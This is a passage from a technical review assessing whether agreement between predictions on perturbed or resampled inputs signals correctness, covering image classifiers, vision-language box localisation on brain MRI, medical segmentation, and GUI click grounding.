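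The bottom row is worse because the errors have become more stable. The AUROC falls to 0.65, and no conversion of the score into a probability can restore it. Someone without labels wouldn't notice the problem, because the share of stable predictions rises from 42% to 66% between the last two rows, which looks like an improvement even though accuracy hasn't changed. Hard inputs can cause both kinds of damage at once if they lower a model's accuracy and make its errors more repeatable, as Althoubi found when switching on a reasoning mode in language models.

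Unstable predictions aren't always wrong, either. In the top row, 90 of them are correct and 70 are wrong, so a user who rejects them all discards more correct predictions than wrong ones.

### Comparing agreement with a free alternative

Agreement could beat chance easily and still be worthless if it only repeats what the maximum softmax probability already shows at no extra cost.

Early results suggested that agreement adds little to ordinary confidence. Bahat and Shakhnarovich tested a classifier on STL-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. They measured disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, comparing the classifier's probabilities for a photograph with those for a perturbed copy. With a horizontal flip, this score had an AUROC of 0.809, against 0.807 for the baseline, maximum softmax probability. The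 other four perturbations did worse than the baseline, and conversion to greyscale reached only 0.708. The following year, Bahat and colleagues reported 0.852 for disagreement and 0.842 for the baseline on ImageNet. But on two classifiers given extra training against misleading images, disagreement fell below the baseline, at 0.801 against 0.813 and 0.825 against 0.842.

The perturbed copies contained more information than the raw disagreement score captured. Bahat and Shakhnarovich also trained a small network to predict errors from the classifier's raw scores. On STL-10 it reached 0.813 with the scores for the original photograph alone, and 0.846 when the scores for all five perturbed copies were added. On ImageNet the copies helped less, raising the result from 0.866 to 0.875, so most of the network's advantage over the baseline of 0.842 came from the training. Unlike a simple agreement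 score, the network also needs labelled images that the classifier gets wrong.

### What it takes to flip a label

Kalita and Singh's explanation for why disagreement adds so little relies on an inequality that holds for any classifier and any perturbation.

Before a classifier calculates probabilities, it gives each class a raw score, or logit, and the class with the highest logit wins. The *logit margin*, γ, is the gap between the two highest. A perturbation changes every logit a little. The *logit displacement*, ‖Δ‖, is the overall size of the change: square the change in each logit, add the squares, and take the square root. The inequality states that a label can flip only if

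γ ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

The proof is short. Suppose "cat" wins on the original image and "dog" wins on the view.

1. On the original image, "cat" leads "dog" by at least γ, because γ is its lead over the closest rival.
2. For "dog" to catch up, that lead has to disappear. If the "cat" logit falls by *a* and the "dog" logit rises by *b*, then *a* + *b* must be at least γ.
3. For any two numbers, (*a* + *b*)² is at most 2(*a*² + *b*²), because the difference between the two is (*a* − *b*)², which can't be negative. So *a* + *b* is at most √2 × √(*a*² + *b*²).
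4. The displacement includes the changes in both of these logits and in all the others, so √(*a*² + *b*²) is at most ‖Δ‖.

Together these steps give the inequality. For instance, if "cat" has a logit of 5 and "dog" has 3, the margin is 2. The smallest change that produces a tie lowers "cat" by 1 and raises "dog" by 1. Its displacement is √2, or about 1.41, and multiplying that by √2 gives the margin of 2. A smaller displacement can't flip the label in any direction. A larger one may flip it, but doesn't have to. For example, adding 10 to every logit is a much larger displacement that leaves the ranking unchanged.

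A flip therefore depends on the margin and on how the logits move. The margin is available from a single run, so the extra runs only add information about how the logits move. Kalita and Singh derive a redundancy condition from this. Suppose that, among images with the same logits on a single run, perturbations displace the logits of correctly and incorrectly classified images in the same way. Then label stability (the share of views that keep the original label), confidence deviation (the average change in the top probability) and the consistency score built from them cannot help to tell the two groups apart. In that case, no score that combines these quantities with the original logits can have a higher AUROC than the best score based on the original logits alone.

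The condition compares agreement with the best possible use of a single run. Maximum softmax probability may fall short of that, so agreement could still beat it in practice. The proof doesn't establish that real perturbations satisfy the condition; that has to be measured.

Kalita and Singh measured what agreement adds to the margin in 84 runs with classifiers whose pretrained main layers they left unchanged. In each run, they sorted the images into ten bands by margin and tested whether the size of the displacement separated correct predictions from errors within each band. The AUROC averaged 0.515 and exceeded 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 runs. Label stability did slightly better within the bands, at 0.535. Adding both measures to a statistical model that already used the margin raised its AUROC by only 0.003 on average.

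On these images, perturbations moved right and wrong predictions by about the same distance, and the predictions that flipped were mostly those that started with little margin. The test isn't quite as strict as the condition, because images with equal margins can differ in their other logits and the test used only the size of the displacement, not its direction. Label stability does depend on direction, and it also showed almost no difference.

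### Tests on clean images

The direct comparison used four collections: CIFAR-10, STL-10, a set of outdoor scenes in six classes, and small retinal scans. Each run covered 1,000 images that nobody had corrupted, and Kalita and Singh repeated every configuration with three random seeds. They tested four families of models:

- Four convolutional networks, an older design that builds up an image from small local patterns. Their main layers were pretrained on ImageNet and frozen, so only a final layer learned the new task.
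- Three vision transformers, a newer design that relates distant parts of an image directly, adapted in the same way.
- Fourteen networks that other developers had trained from start to finish on CIFAR-10.
- A mixed set of 13 networks with frozen main layers, tested on CIFAR-10.

The table gives each score's AUROC for separating correct predictions from errors. The relevant comparison is within each row, because the families differ in how many errors they make and how hard those errors are to spot.

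| Family | Maximum softmax probability | Logit margin | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Vision transformers | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Mixed set of 13 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 |

The consistency score was worse than the free baseline in every family. For the frozen convolutional networks, it was worse by 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073), and it was worse in all 16 combinations of network and collection. In the other families, it beat the baseline in 9 of 117 runs. Label stability, the part of the score closest to the everyday idea of agreement, did much worse than the combined score.

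The deficit varied with the images. For the frozen convolutional networks, it was about 0.08 on CIFAR-10 and the retinal scans but only about 0.03 on the two collections of larger photographs. The perturbations also flipped roughly three times as many labels on the small images, so they may have been too strong there. Weaker perturbations might have narrowed the deficit, but they seem unlikely to have reversed it, because the baseline also did better on the larger photographs.

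The agreement scores were worse than the logit margin at catching confident mistakes, which the baseline misses by definition. Each run had about 600 predictions with a top probability of 0.90 or more, of which about 15 were wrong. On these predictions, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508 and the consistency score 0.692, while the logit margin, which like the baseline needs no extra model runs, reached 0.773. Combining the scores didn't help either. When Kalita and Singh added label stability to a model that used the top probability and the margin, its AUROC rose by 0.001. When they added confidence deviation as well, the AUROC fell to 0.001 below its original value.

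Confidence deviation misses a switch between two equally confident labels, but this flaw does not seem to explain these results. Kalita and Singh tried three other versions, two of which register such a switch. The best of the three raised the AUROC for the frozen convolutional networks from 0.819 to 0.833, still more than 0.04 below the baseline. Changing the weights of the two halves made almost no difference.

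These results are for ordinary images and classifiers that report probabilities. The same study found that consistency did add information in some cases where noise or a deliberate attack had made the probabilities misleading.

### Averaging the views

Test-time augmentation did beat the baseline in one case, although Kalita and Singh had predicted that no score of this kind would do so on clean images. They averaged the class probabilities over flipped and slightly shifted copies of each image and used the averaged confidence as the score. On the 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.939, against 0.920 for a single run. On the mixed set of 13 networks, it only equalled the baseline, at 0.865, but agreement between the labels of the augmented copies scored 0.742.

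Averaging keeps something that disagreement discards, which is the level of the probabilities. Consider three photographs that a classifier labels "cat" on every view:

| Photograph | Probability of "cat" on four views | Average | Spread between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.90, 0.97, 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.80, 0.55, 0.60, 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.51, 0.51, 0.51, 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |

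Label stability is perfect for all three. A score based on the spread ranks C first, although C's probability is barely above one half on every view. The average puts A first and C last. It also corrects the single-run score for B, whose 0.80 on the original image seems to be high only because of how that image happened to be framed.

Kalita and Singh produced a real case like photograph C when they stopped training one classifier's final layer very early. The classifier had an accuracy of 79% but an average confidence of only 26%. Its probabilities hardly changed under perturbation, so its average consistency score was 0.945, close to the fully trained version's 0.955.

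Kalita and Singh suggest that averaging works because it improves on a single run's rough estimate of the probabilities, whereas agreement is a second, noisier estimate of the same thing. That seems right, but it is in slight tension with their redundancy argument. An average over views also depends only on the original logits and the displacements, so if the condition held exactly, averaging couldn't beat the best single-run score either. Either maximum softmax probability wasn't the best available score for these networks, or flips and shifts displace their right and wrong predictions differently. The displacement test can't show which, because it used other networks and other perturbations.

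A 2020 paper by Bahat and Shakhnarovich also supports averaging. They replaced the disagreement score with an average over about 12 to 40 perturbed copies of each image, and this beat maximum softmax probability on all five image collections they tried. On a ranking scale from 0 for the worst possible order to 100 for a perfect one, the gain was usually between 1 and 3 points. For their most accurate ImageNet classifier, for example, the score rose from 86.2 to 87.3.

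The large exception was a collection of house-number photographs, where the score rose from 69.0 to 83.9. If a user tolerated errors in 1% of accepted predictions, the classifier could keep 17% of its predictions with the baseline and 56% with averaging. On ImageNet, the gain at the same tolerance was less than 2 percentage points.

Their tests of individual perturbations suggest that the benefit comes from combining views. On CIFAR-100, confidence on the original image ranked predictions better than confidence on any single perturbed copy they list. For example, the original scored 85.8 and a copy rotated by 3 degrees scored 80.4. But an average over the original and 40 copies did better than the original alone. However, they used a small set of labelled images to choose the perturbations for each collection, and the baseline had no such tuning.

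### When a model returns no probabilities

Agreement adds much more when a closed system returns only a label. Without probabilities, the user can't compute a maximum softmax probability or average probabilities. After one run, the user can only trust every prediction equally, which gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5. With repeated queries, Pitas and Arbel obtained AUROCs of about 0.88 to 0.90 on CIFAR-10.

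Their theory also fits the negative results above. Pitas and Arbel derived their formula for turning agreement into confidence for a two-class classifier, as an approximation of the softmax probability that the system computed but didn't release. On this account, agreement measures ordinary confidence indirectly, so it is worth computing mainly when the softmax probability isn't available.

Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) note in *Pinocchio* that many commercial language models don't return the probabilities of their output. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) obtained probabilities for the first word or word-piece of an answer from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but the other closed services tested either rejected the request or returned nothing usable.

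Other reliability scores also work without a model's probabilities. Hayes and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate whether a language model's answer is correct. It had an AUROC of 0.862 on new answers from the seven language models it was trained on, and it takes only one run per answer. One can also ask a model how confident it is. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared eight scores that need no access to a model's internals, using models that click on screenshots. On a difficult set of screenshots, stated confidence was the best of the eight for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with an AUROC of 0.856, though a different score was best for the OpenAI and Anthropic models. For a closed model, the main advantage of agreement over these options is that it needs neither a trained detector nor a model that can judge its own answers.

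For boxes and clicks, even full access to the model's probabilities may not be enough to judge how uncertain a prediction is. A vision-language model often writes a coordinate as text, one digit at a time. Suppose it gives equal probability to 199 and 200 as the left edge of a box. Its first digit is then split evenly between 1 and 2, although the two boxes almost coincide. An even split between 100 and 900 produces the same uncertainty in the first digit, but those boxes are in different parts of the image. The overlap between boxes predicted from several views distinguishes the two cases because it measures disagreement as a distance on the image. Kalita and Singh's results for class labels therefore don't settle whether agreement is redundant for localisation.

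## How well does agreement track localisation accuracy in medical images?

The brain-scan experiments with Dynamic Decision Learning directly test agreement between boxes. Li and colleagues used four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, with 3, 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Without changing the parameters, they ran each model on the original scan and seven views of it, then compared each box's reliability score with its IoU against an expert-drawn box.

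BTD, the set of common tumours, has 293 test scans: 124 of pituitary tumours, 91 of meningiomas and 78 of gliomas. NOVA, the set of 281 rare conditions, has 906 brain MRI examinations. These come from Eurorad, an archive of teaching cases, according to *GAZE* (2026), which tests AI systems on the same scans. Li and colleagues set aside 100 of the NOVA examinations and tested on the other 806.

Li and colleagues used those 100 scans, and another 100 from BTD, to tune the written instruction. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote candidate instructions. They measured how accurately the vision-language model placed boxes under each one, showed Gemini the best and worst, and asked for a better version. They repeated this until the top three instructions performed almost identically. The best instruction for the 3B model on NOVA was to look for areas of unusual brightness, irregular texture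 or mass-like structure. The NOVA test is therefore somewhat easier than a hospital's first use of the model on unfamiliar scans, because they had already tuned the instruction on 100 labelled examples from the same archive.

### Ranking and level

| Scans | Model | Mean IoU | Mean score | Mean absolute error | Correlation of score with IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOVA | 3B | 0.231 | 0.747 | 0.532 | 0.096 |
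| NOVA | 7B | 0.254 | 0.624 | 0.395 | 0.331 |
| NOVA | 32B | 0.314 | 0.632 | 0.341 | 0.528 |
| NOVA | 72B | 0.357 | 0.680 | 0.340 | 0.535 |
| BTD | 3B | 0.357 | 0.803 | 0.492 | 0.052 |
| BTD | 7B | 0.309 | 0.715 | 0.467 | −0.037 |
| BTD | 32B | 0.419 | 0.705 | 0.310 | 0.622 |
| BTD | 72B | 0.501 | 0.733 | 0.282 | 0.597 |

On NOVA, the correlation rises with model size but hardly changes between 32B and 72B. On BTD, it is close to zero for the two smaller models and about 0.6 for the two larger ones. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance in IoU that a straight-line fit to the scores accounts for, which on NOVA is about 29% for the 72B model and less than 1% for the 3B model. A doctor who reviewed the 72B model's boxes from the highest score down would tend to see the better ones first, but with many exceptions.

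The scores are not well calibrated, contrary to Li and colleagues' description. In their own results, the 72B model's mean score on NOVA is 0.680 and its mean IoU is 0.357, so the score overstates accuracy by 0.323 on average. The mean absolute error is only slightly larger, at 0.340. The gap between these two figures would be much wider if many boxes had scores below their true IoU, so nearly all of the error comes from overestimates.

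Li and colleagues also sorted boxes into ten bands by score and plotted each band's mean IoU. They describe the 32B model's curve as strongly aligned with the diagonal, where score and IoU are equal. But on NOVA this model's mean score is 0.632 and its mean IoU is 0.314, so the curve must lie about 0.32 below the diagonal on average, weighting each band by its number of boxes.

The formula produces some of this overstatement. A match needs an IoU of only 0.1, so a box matched in all seven views scores at least 0.64 (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1), even though its IoU with the expert's box can be as low as 0.

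The mean score is also a poor guide to which model is more accurate. The 3B model has the highest mean score on both sets, although it is the least accurate of the four on NOVA and the second least accurate on BTD. It draws its boxes in much the same place from view to view, even though that place is often wrong.

### Correcting the level

A user who has some labelled scans of the kind the model will be used on can correct the level of the scores by fitting a line that converts them to expected IoUs. The line passes through the average score and average IoU, and its slope is the correlation times the standard deviation of the IoUs, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. For the 72B model on NOVA, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.191. Assuming, for illustration, that the IoUs have a standard deviation of 0.30, the slope would be 0.535 × 0.30 / 0.191, or 0.84. Scores of 0.95,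 0.68 and 0.50 would then become expected IoUs of 0.58, 0.36 and 0.21.

These values would be right on average, but the boxes would stay in the same order and the individual estimates would still be rough. The line would typically be off from a box's true IoU by about 0.25, compared with 0.30 for predicting the mean IoU for every box.

For the 3B model on BTD, the same procedure would turn scores of 0.50 and 1.00 into expected IoUs of about 0.33 and 0.38. The corrected scores would be accurate on average, but so close together that they would be nearly useless for choosing between boxes.

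Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, observed the same limit on photographs of the retina. He fitted temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's raw scores by a constant, but it did not change how well uncertainty identified wrong pixels (the AUROC was 0.881 before and after). In this case, calibration got slightly worse, with the calibration error rising from 0.035 to 0.039.

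The labelled scans have to come from the target data. Subtracting the 72B model's overstatement on BTD (0.232) from its scores on NOVA would still leave those scores too high by 0.09. With a standard deviation of 0.30, 100 labelled boxes would be enough to estimate the mean IoU to within about 0.06. The 100 scans already used to choose the instruction aren't ideal for this, because the chosen instruction will tend to score a little higher on them than on new scans.

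### Does the score work better on harder scans?

Li and colleagues claim that calibration gets stronger as the task gets harder, and that small models' scores become informative only on difficult scans. The correlations for the 3B and 7B models are indeed higher on NOVA than on BTD, but those for the 32B and 72B models are lower. Only the 7B model has a lower mean absolute error on NOVA.

Sample size explains why the 3B model's correlation is significant on one dataset but not the other. If each test image supplied one scored box, a correlation of 0.096 would be distinguishable from zero with NOVA's 806 images (p ≈ 0.006) but not with BTD's 293 (p ≈ 0.10). The difference between the model's two correlations, 0.096 and 0.052, is well within the range expected by chance, so calling only one of them significant makes them look further apart than they are.

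The 7B model's fall from 0.331 on NOVA to −0.037 on BTD is much too large to be chance under the same assumption. A narrower range of scores can weaken a correlation, but it explains little of this fall. The standard deviation of the model's scores was 0.180 on BTD and 0.209 on NOVA, a difference that would lower a correlation of 0.331 only to about 0.29, according to the usual correction for a restricted range.

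The two larger models provide weak evidence in the other direction. The 32B model's advantage on BTD is borderline (p ≈ 0.04), and the 72B model's could easily be due to chance. The claim about difficulty therefore depends on one model out of four. That model was also less accurate than the 3B model on the "easy" set, which suggests that something about these tumour scans or the tuned instruction lowered its accuracy.

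Model size seems to explain the differences in correlation better than difficulty does. The two larger models have correlations above 0.5 on both sets, and the two smaller models don't exceed 0.5 on either. But all four models belong to one family, so a 32B model from another family might behave differently.

### Lesions without a box

Another weakness of the comparison between the two sets is that the scores cover only the boxes a model draws. If a model marks only obvious lesions, the correlation omits the faint ones. The number omitted can differ between models and between sets, which could raise or lower the correlation without any change in how well agreement works as a reliability score.

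Many lesions in NOVA go undetected. *Enhancing Brain MRI Anomaly Detection and Reasoning with ROI Rethink* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B on it and counted a lesion as found if a box reached an IoU of 0.3. The model found 397 of 1,068 lesions and drew 525 false boxes. Even a perfect reliability score could only separate the 397 good boxes from the 525 bad ones. The other 671 lesions, 63% of the total, would have no score. This share would differ under Dynamic Decision Learning because the test did not use its tuned instruction, but only detecting more lesions can reduce it.

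### Views, resampling and matching

Li and colleagues conclude that varying the image gives a more reliable signal than resampling, but their experiment measures something slightly different, the accuracy of averaged boxes. They compared boxes averaged over eight random outputs for the same scan with boxes averaged over the original scan and seven views. The table gives mean average precision on NOVA for both, along with a single run using the original instruction and the full method, which matches boxes across views instead of averaging them.

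| Model | IoU threshold | Single run, original instruction | Resampled, averaged | Views, averaged | Views, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.25 | 0.221 | 0.274 | 0.319 | 0.298 |
| 3B | 0.75 | 0.040 | 0.052 | 0.042 | 0.066 |
| 7B | 0.25 | 0.286 | 0.321 | 0.370 | 0.369 |
| 7B | 0.75 | 0.036 | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.075 |
| 32B | 0.25 | 0.406 | 0.416 | 0.445 | 0.454 |
| 32B | 0.75 | 0.058 | 0.049 | 0.065 | 0.096 |
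| 72B | 0.25 | 0.411 | 0.457 | 0.487 | 0.500 |
| 72B | 0.75 | 0.065 | 0.060 | 0.078 | 0.107 |

Averaging over views did better than averaging over resampled outputs in every row except the 3B model at the strict threshold. This result shows which set of boxes gives the better average, but it doesn't test which kind of disagreement better exposes wrong boxes. Li and colleagues resampled at a temperature of 1.0, which makes the choice of each token quite random and probably made the boxes themselves worse. At the strict threshold, the two larger models did worse with eight resampled outputs and a tuned instruction than with one ordinary run and the original instruction. To compare the two kinds of disagreement fairly, one would compute the same agreement score from each set of boxes and correlate both scores with IoU.

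At the strict threshold, matching gave the 7B model nearly twice the precision that averaging did. At the loose threshold, it lowered the 3B model's accuracy somewhat and made almost no difference to the 7B model. It isn't clear why matching helped at the strict threshold. The algorithm, as Li and colleagues set it out, returns the boxes from the original scan with scores attached, but elsewhere they describe it as stabilising the coordinates. If the boxes don't move, some of the gain may come from their order, because mean average precision is higher when correct boxes come first. In that case, the gain would be indirect evidence that the scores rank boxes usefully.

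The tuned instruction also accounts for part of the improvement. On NOVA, a rival method that only searches for a better instruction raised the 3B model's score at the loose threshold from 0.221 to 0.282, close to the full method's 0.298. At the strict threshold, it scored 0.049 compared with the full method's 0.066, so the views seem to matter more for exact placement.

On BTD, the full method lowered the 3B model's precision at the loose threshold from 0.418 to 0.403 and raised the 72B model's from 0.571 to 0.650. Training on labelled scans was often better there. When Li and colleagues trained the 7B model itself on the 100 development scans, it reached 0.578 at the loose threshold, compared with 0.383 under Dynamic Decision Learning. On NOVA, the two methods were almost level at that threshold (0.360 and 0.369), and Dynamic Decision Learning did better at the strict one (0.075 against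 0.044). NOVA covers 281 conditions, so most can have had at most one example among the 100 training scans, and many had none.

Li and colleagues kept the number of views and the weights in the score fixed, and didn't compare the score with any other measure of confidence. A study of ordinary photographs suggests that another measure could work better. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) tested vision-language models on finding the object that a phrase describes. With the amount of computation controlled, an uncertainty estimate based on retrieving similar examples was better at ranking correct boxes above incorrect ones than agreement across perturbed copies was. Adding the perturbed copies to that estimate improved it.

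### Agreement between outlines

Medical researchers have studied agreement for longer in *segmentation* than for boxes. In segmentation, a model outlines a structure pixel by pixel. Researchers usually measure its accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. Dice gives a higher score than IoU for the same partial overlap. For example, an IoU of one third is a Dice score of one half.

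The correlations here can be much higher than on NOVA. In *Segmentation Confidence for Arbitrary CNNs*, Oguz, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to outline the placenta on ultrasound and two parts of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, on MRI. They ran the networks on flipped copies of each scan and mapped how much the predictions varied at each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel). They then removed the most uncertain voxels from the outline in steps, giving it a high confidence score if it lost little volume and a low one if it shrank quickly.

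For the front part of the hippocampus, this score's correlation with Dice ranged from 0.757 to 0.785 across four repeats of the experiment. An older measure, based only on how much the total volume varies between copies, had correlations of −0.247 to −0.668. Negative correlations are expected for this measure because more variation should mean lower accuracy, but they were weaker and much less consistent. Both measures used the same predictions, so the difference comes entirely from how each measure summarises them. Two outlines of equal volume can lie in different places, and a measure based on volume alone can't detect the difference.

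The conditions were favourable, however, because each network had learned one structure, every scan contained it, and the test scans came from the same collections as the training scans. The new score's advantage also mostly disappeared when Oguz and colleagues tested three-dimensional networks with random noise instead of flips. They compared the Dice scores of scans flagged for unusually low confidence with those of the remaining scans. For the front part of the hippocampus, the difference was 0.05 to 0.08 with the new score and 0.05 to 0.07 with the old one.

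Ordinary confidence is a weaker alternative to agreement in segmentation than it was for class labels. *Beyond Ground Truth* (2026) averaged a model's confidence over each of 500 dental images and found a correlation of −0.139 with Dice. When the model outlined almost nothing, it labelled nearly every pixel as background with high confidence, so some of the worst predictions had the highest averages.

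Blank outlines can also inflate an agreement score. In *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation*, Gupta and Singla (2026) trained a model to outline polyps, which are growths in the bowel, and tested it on 1,223 images from four other collections. They counted a prediction as a failure if its Dice score was below 0.5. They ran the model on each image and eight altered copies, then tried several ways of using the results to flag failures. The best method counted how many times the model outlined nothing, and it detected failures with an AUROC of 0.905.

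In 177 of these images, the model had outlined nothing on the original. All were failures that anyone could have spotted from the missing outline. Without them, the AUROC fell to 0.621, which shows how much of a high AUROC can come from failures that are obvious without a score. On the remaining images, overlap with the outline from a second, independently trained model had an AUROC of 0.876. This isn't a fair comparison between changing the image and changing the model, because the first signal counts blank outlines and the second measures overlap.

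Gupta and Singla also varied how independent the second model was. On the full set, agreement with a model of a different design had an AUROC of 0.960, and agreement with one of the same design but a different random start had 0.923. Agreement with MedSAM, a large medical model with a very different design, had only 0.863. MedSAM needs a box marking the location as input, and that box came from the first model's prediction, so the two tended to make the same location mistakes.

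Whether it is better to vary the image or the network probably depends on the type of error. Maganti compared the two for outlining blood vessels in the retina, where most errors occur along edges and at thin tips. Disagreement among predictions for flipped and quarter-turned images identified wrong pixels with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.833 for five separately trained networks and 0.722 for 30 runs with dropout. Flipping or turning an image changes how a network processes thin lines, which may be why it exposes these errors. The margin over dropout is uncertain because Maganti elsewhere reports an AUROC of 0.838 for dropout, also with 30 runs. The test also had only 20 images, and ranking pixels within an image is a different task from deciding which images or boxes to trust.

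The method of summarising matters for dropout too. *An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty-Error Correlation* (2025) found that the variance across dropout runs was a poor guide to errors in outlines of brain tumours. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) instead averaged the Dice overlap between every pair of outlines. They tested this on six datasets, most of which included a shift such as scans from new hospitals or scanners. It ranked second of all the methods when the outlines came from dropout and first when they came from five separately trained networks. For test-time augmentation, *Better than Average* (2026) found that the uncertainty was concentrated closely around the errors, so a summary based on small patches of the image was among the best at detecting failures.

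The benchmark by Zenk and colleagues has examples of both faults found in the brain-scan scores. On lung scans of Covid patients, average overlap between the networks was far from the true Dice score, though this needn't harm the ranking and labelled scans could correct it. The other fault, which labelled scans couldn't correct, appeared on some kidney scans. All five networks outlined the same mass outside the kidneys, so overlap was high and the failure went unnoticed.

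Experts also disagree about where a lesion or landmark is, and *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) argues that test-time augmentation probably misses this source of uncertainty. A model that has learned one radiologist's habit of drawing loose boxes can draw the same box on every view and still have a low IoU if the reference was drawn by a colleague who prefers tighter ones.

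## Does agreement identify correct clicks on computer screens?

*Graphical user interface (GUI) grounding* means finding the point on a screenshot that a written instruction refers to. AI systems that operate computers depend on it, and a wrong click can delete a file or send a message. Benchmarks count a click as correct if it falls inside the true box around the target, so there is no partial overlap to judge.

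The benchmarks also vary widely in difficulty. ScreenSpot-v2 contains ordinary phone, web and desktop screens. ScreenSpot-Pro contains high-resolution screenshots of professional software, such as CAD programs, and its targets are often tiny. The four open models that Kumar and colleagues tested clicked correctly on 88% to 96% of ScreenSpot-v2 examples but only 27% to 58% of ScreenSpot-Pro examples.

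### How far clicks move

In *MVP*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) added a 28-pixel border to ScreenSpot-Pro screenshots and compared where the model GTA1-7B clicked with and without it. The border moved the clicks by 193 pixels on average, far more than the size of a typical target. The model was right on 49.8% of the original screenshots, but at least one of its two clicks was right on 57.5%.

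The border hardly affected overall accuracy, because it turned 7.3% of the answers from right to wrong and 7.8% from wrong to right. Both clicks were right on about 42.5% of the screenshots. In those cases, both clicks are inside the same small target, so they can't be far apart. Nearly all the movement must come from the other 57.5%, where it averages more than 300 pixels. This is encouraging for agreement scores, which work only if wrong clicks move more than right ones. But a few jumps across a 4K screen could produce the same average, so many wrong clicks may not have moved at all.

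Clicks moved more on larger screenshots and when the target was smaller. The model is therefore least stable on the screens where it is least accurate.

Multi-view prediction (MVP) uses this instability to choose a better click. It finds the parts of the screenshot that the model attends to most when it writes its coordinates. It crops four regions of 1,280 by 720 pixels around them, doubles their width and height, and runs the model on each enlarged crop and on the full screenshot. It then converts the five clicks back to the original coordinates, groups those within 14 pixels of a common centre, and returns the centre of the largest group.

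Tests on GTA1-7B separate the effect of the crops from the effect of agreement:

| How the final click is chosen | Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|
| Single run on the full screenshot | 49.8% |
| Average of the clicks from all views | 46.6% |
| One of the clicks, picked at random | 55.7% |
| Largest group of clicks | 61.7% |
| Largest group, using bordered copies instead of crops | 57.3% |

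A click picked at random was right 5.9 points more often than a single run, so about half of the improvement came from making the target easier to see. Choosing the largest group added another 6 points. The bordered copies are better evidence for agreement, because a border doesn't enlarge anything and a single run with a border was no more accurate than one without, so most of the 7.5-point gain in the last row must come from the grouping. Averaging the clicks did worse than a single run, as expected when some clicks land on different buttons.

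These results show that agreement helps choose among several clicks on the same screenshot. A user deciding whether to let a click go ahead needs to know whether a click from a large group on one screenshot is more likely to be right than a click from a small group on another. Zhang and colleagues report gains in accuracy but not this comparison. They also found that extra views didn't reliably help, because the clicks tend to gather around a few fixed positions. That doesn't fit well with their explanation that wrong clicks scatter arbitrarily. If wrong clicks return to the same few places, some of them will form large groups.

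### Voting with repeated samples

Du, Yan and colleagues (2025) also looked for consensus in *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency*, but by resampling. Their method, GUI-RC, draws 64 random outputs for each screenshot. Each predicted box gives one vote to every pixel inside it, and the method returns the largest connected area with the highest number of votes. For example, if three boxes at the same height run from 100 to 160, from 110 to 170 and from 300 to 360, GUI-RC returns the strip from 110 to 160, where each pixel has two votes. If a model returns points instead of boxes, GUI-RC draws a square of 50 by 50 pixels around each one.

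Voting raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which returns boxes, from 86.5% to 88.5% on ScreenSpot-v2 and from 19.8% to 24.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro. The gains were smaller for models that return points, and the accuracy of one of these, InternVL3-8B, fell by 0.8 percentage points on ScreenSpot-Pro. The fixed square may be the cause, since its size doesn't change with the model's estimate of the target's size.

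Both studies tested UI-TARS-1.5-7B. On ScreenSpot-Pro, 64 samples of the unchanged screenshot raised its accuracy from 40.9% to 41.2%, while four crops and the full image raised it from 41.9% to 56.1%. The crops also enlarged the target, so this isn't a clean comparison of perturbation and resampling. But it does show that resampling the same screenshot may reveal little about which click is correct.

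Du and colleagues also used the votes as a reward for further training without labels, which raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 80.1% to 85.1% on ScreenSpot-v2. They doubled the sampling temperature before voting again because the trained model's outputs were more concentrated. This training rewards agreement whether or not the agreed location is correct, so it may make a model more accurate but its agreement score less informative.

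### The distance between a first and a second click

Many systems already predict each click twice. They run the model on the full screenshot, enlarge the area around the first predicted click, and run the model again on that area to get the final click. *Zoom Consistency* (Kim and Chelikavada, 2026) computes a confidence score from the position of the second click, which requires no further runs. The score is also called zoom consistency, but "zoom distance" is a clearer name because a larger value means that the two clicks agree less.

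Suppose both images use coordinates from 0 to 1,000. The target is at *t*, and the first click is at *p* = *t* + *e*, where *e* is its error. The crop is centred on *p*, and its sides are a fraction *r* of the original. A point *q* on the screenshot then appears in the enlarged crop at

(*q* − *p*)/*r* + (500, 500)

If the second click hits the target exactly, putting *t* in place of *q* gives its position as −*e*/*r* + (500, 500). Its distance from the centre of the crop is therefore

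*c* = |*e*|/*r*

For example, suppose the target is at (600, 400) and the first click is at (630, 440), an error of 50. With a crop ratio of 0.5, the target appears at (440, 420) in the crop, and its distance from the centre is 50 divided by 0.5, or 100.

Kim and Chelikavada give three conditions under which the formula fails:

- The first click misses by so much that the target is outside the crop. With a ratio of 0.5, this happens when the error exceeds 250 units in either direction.
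- The second click has an error of its own, which can change the distance by up to the size of that error.
- The crop extends past the edge of the screenshot, so the software has to cut it off and its centre moves.

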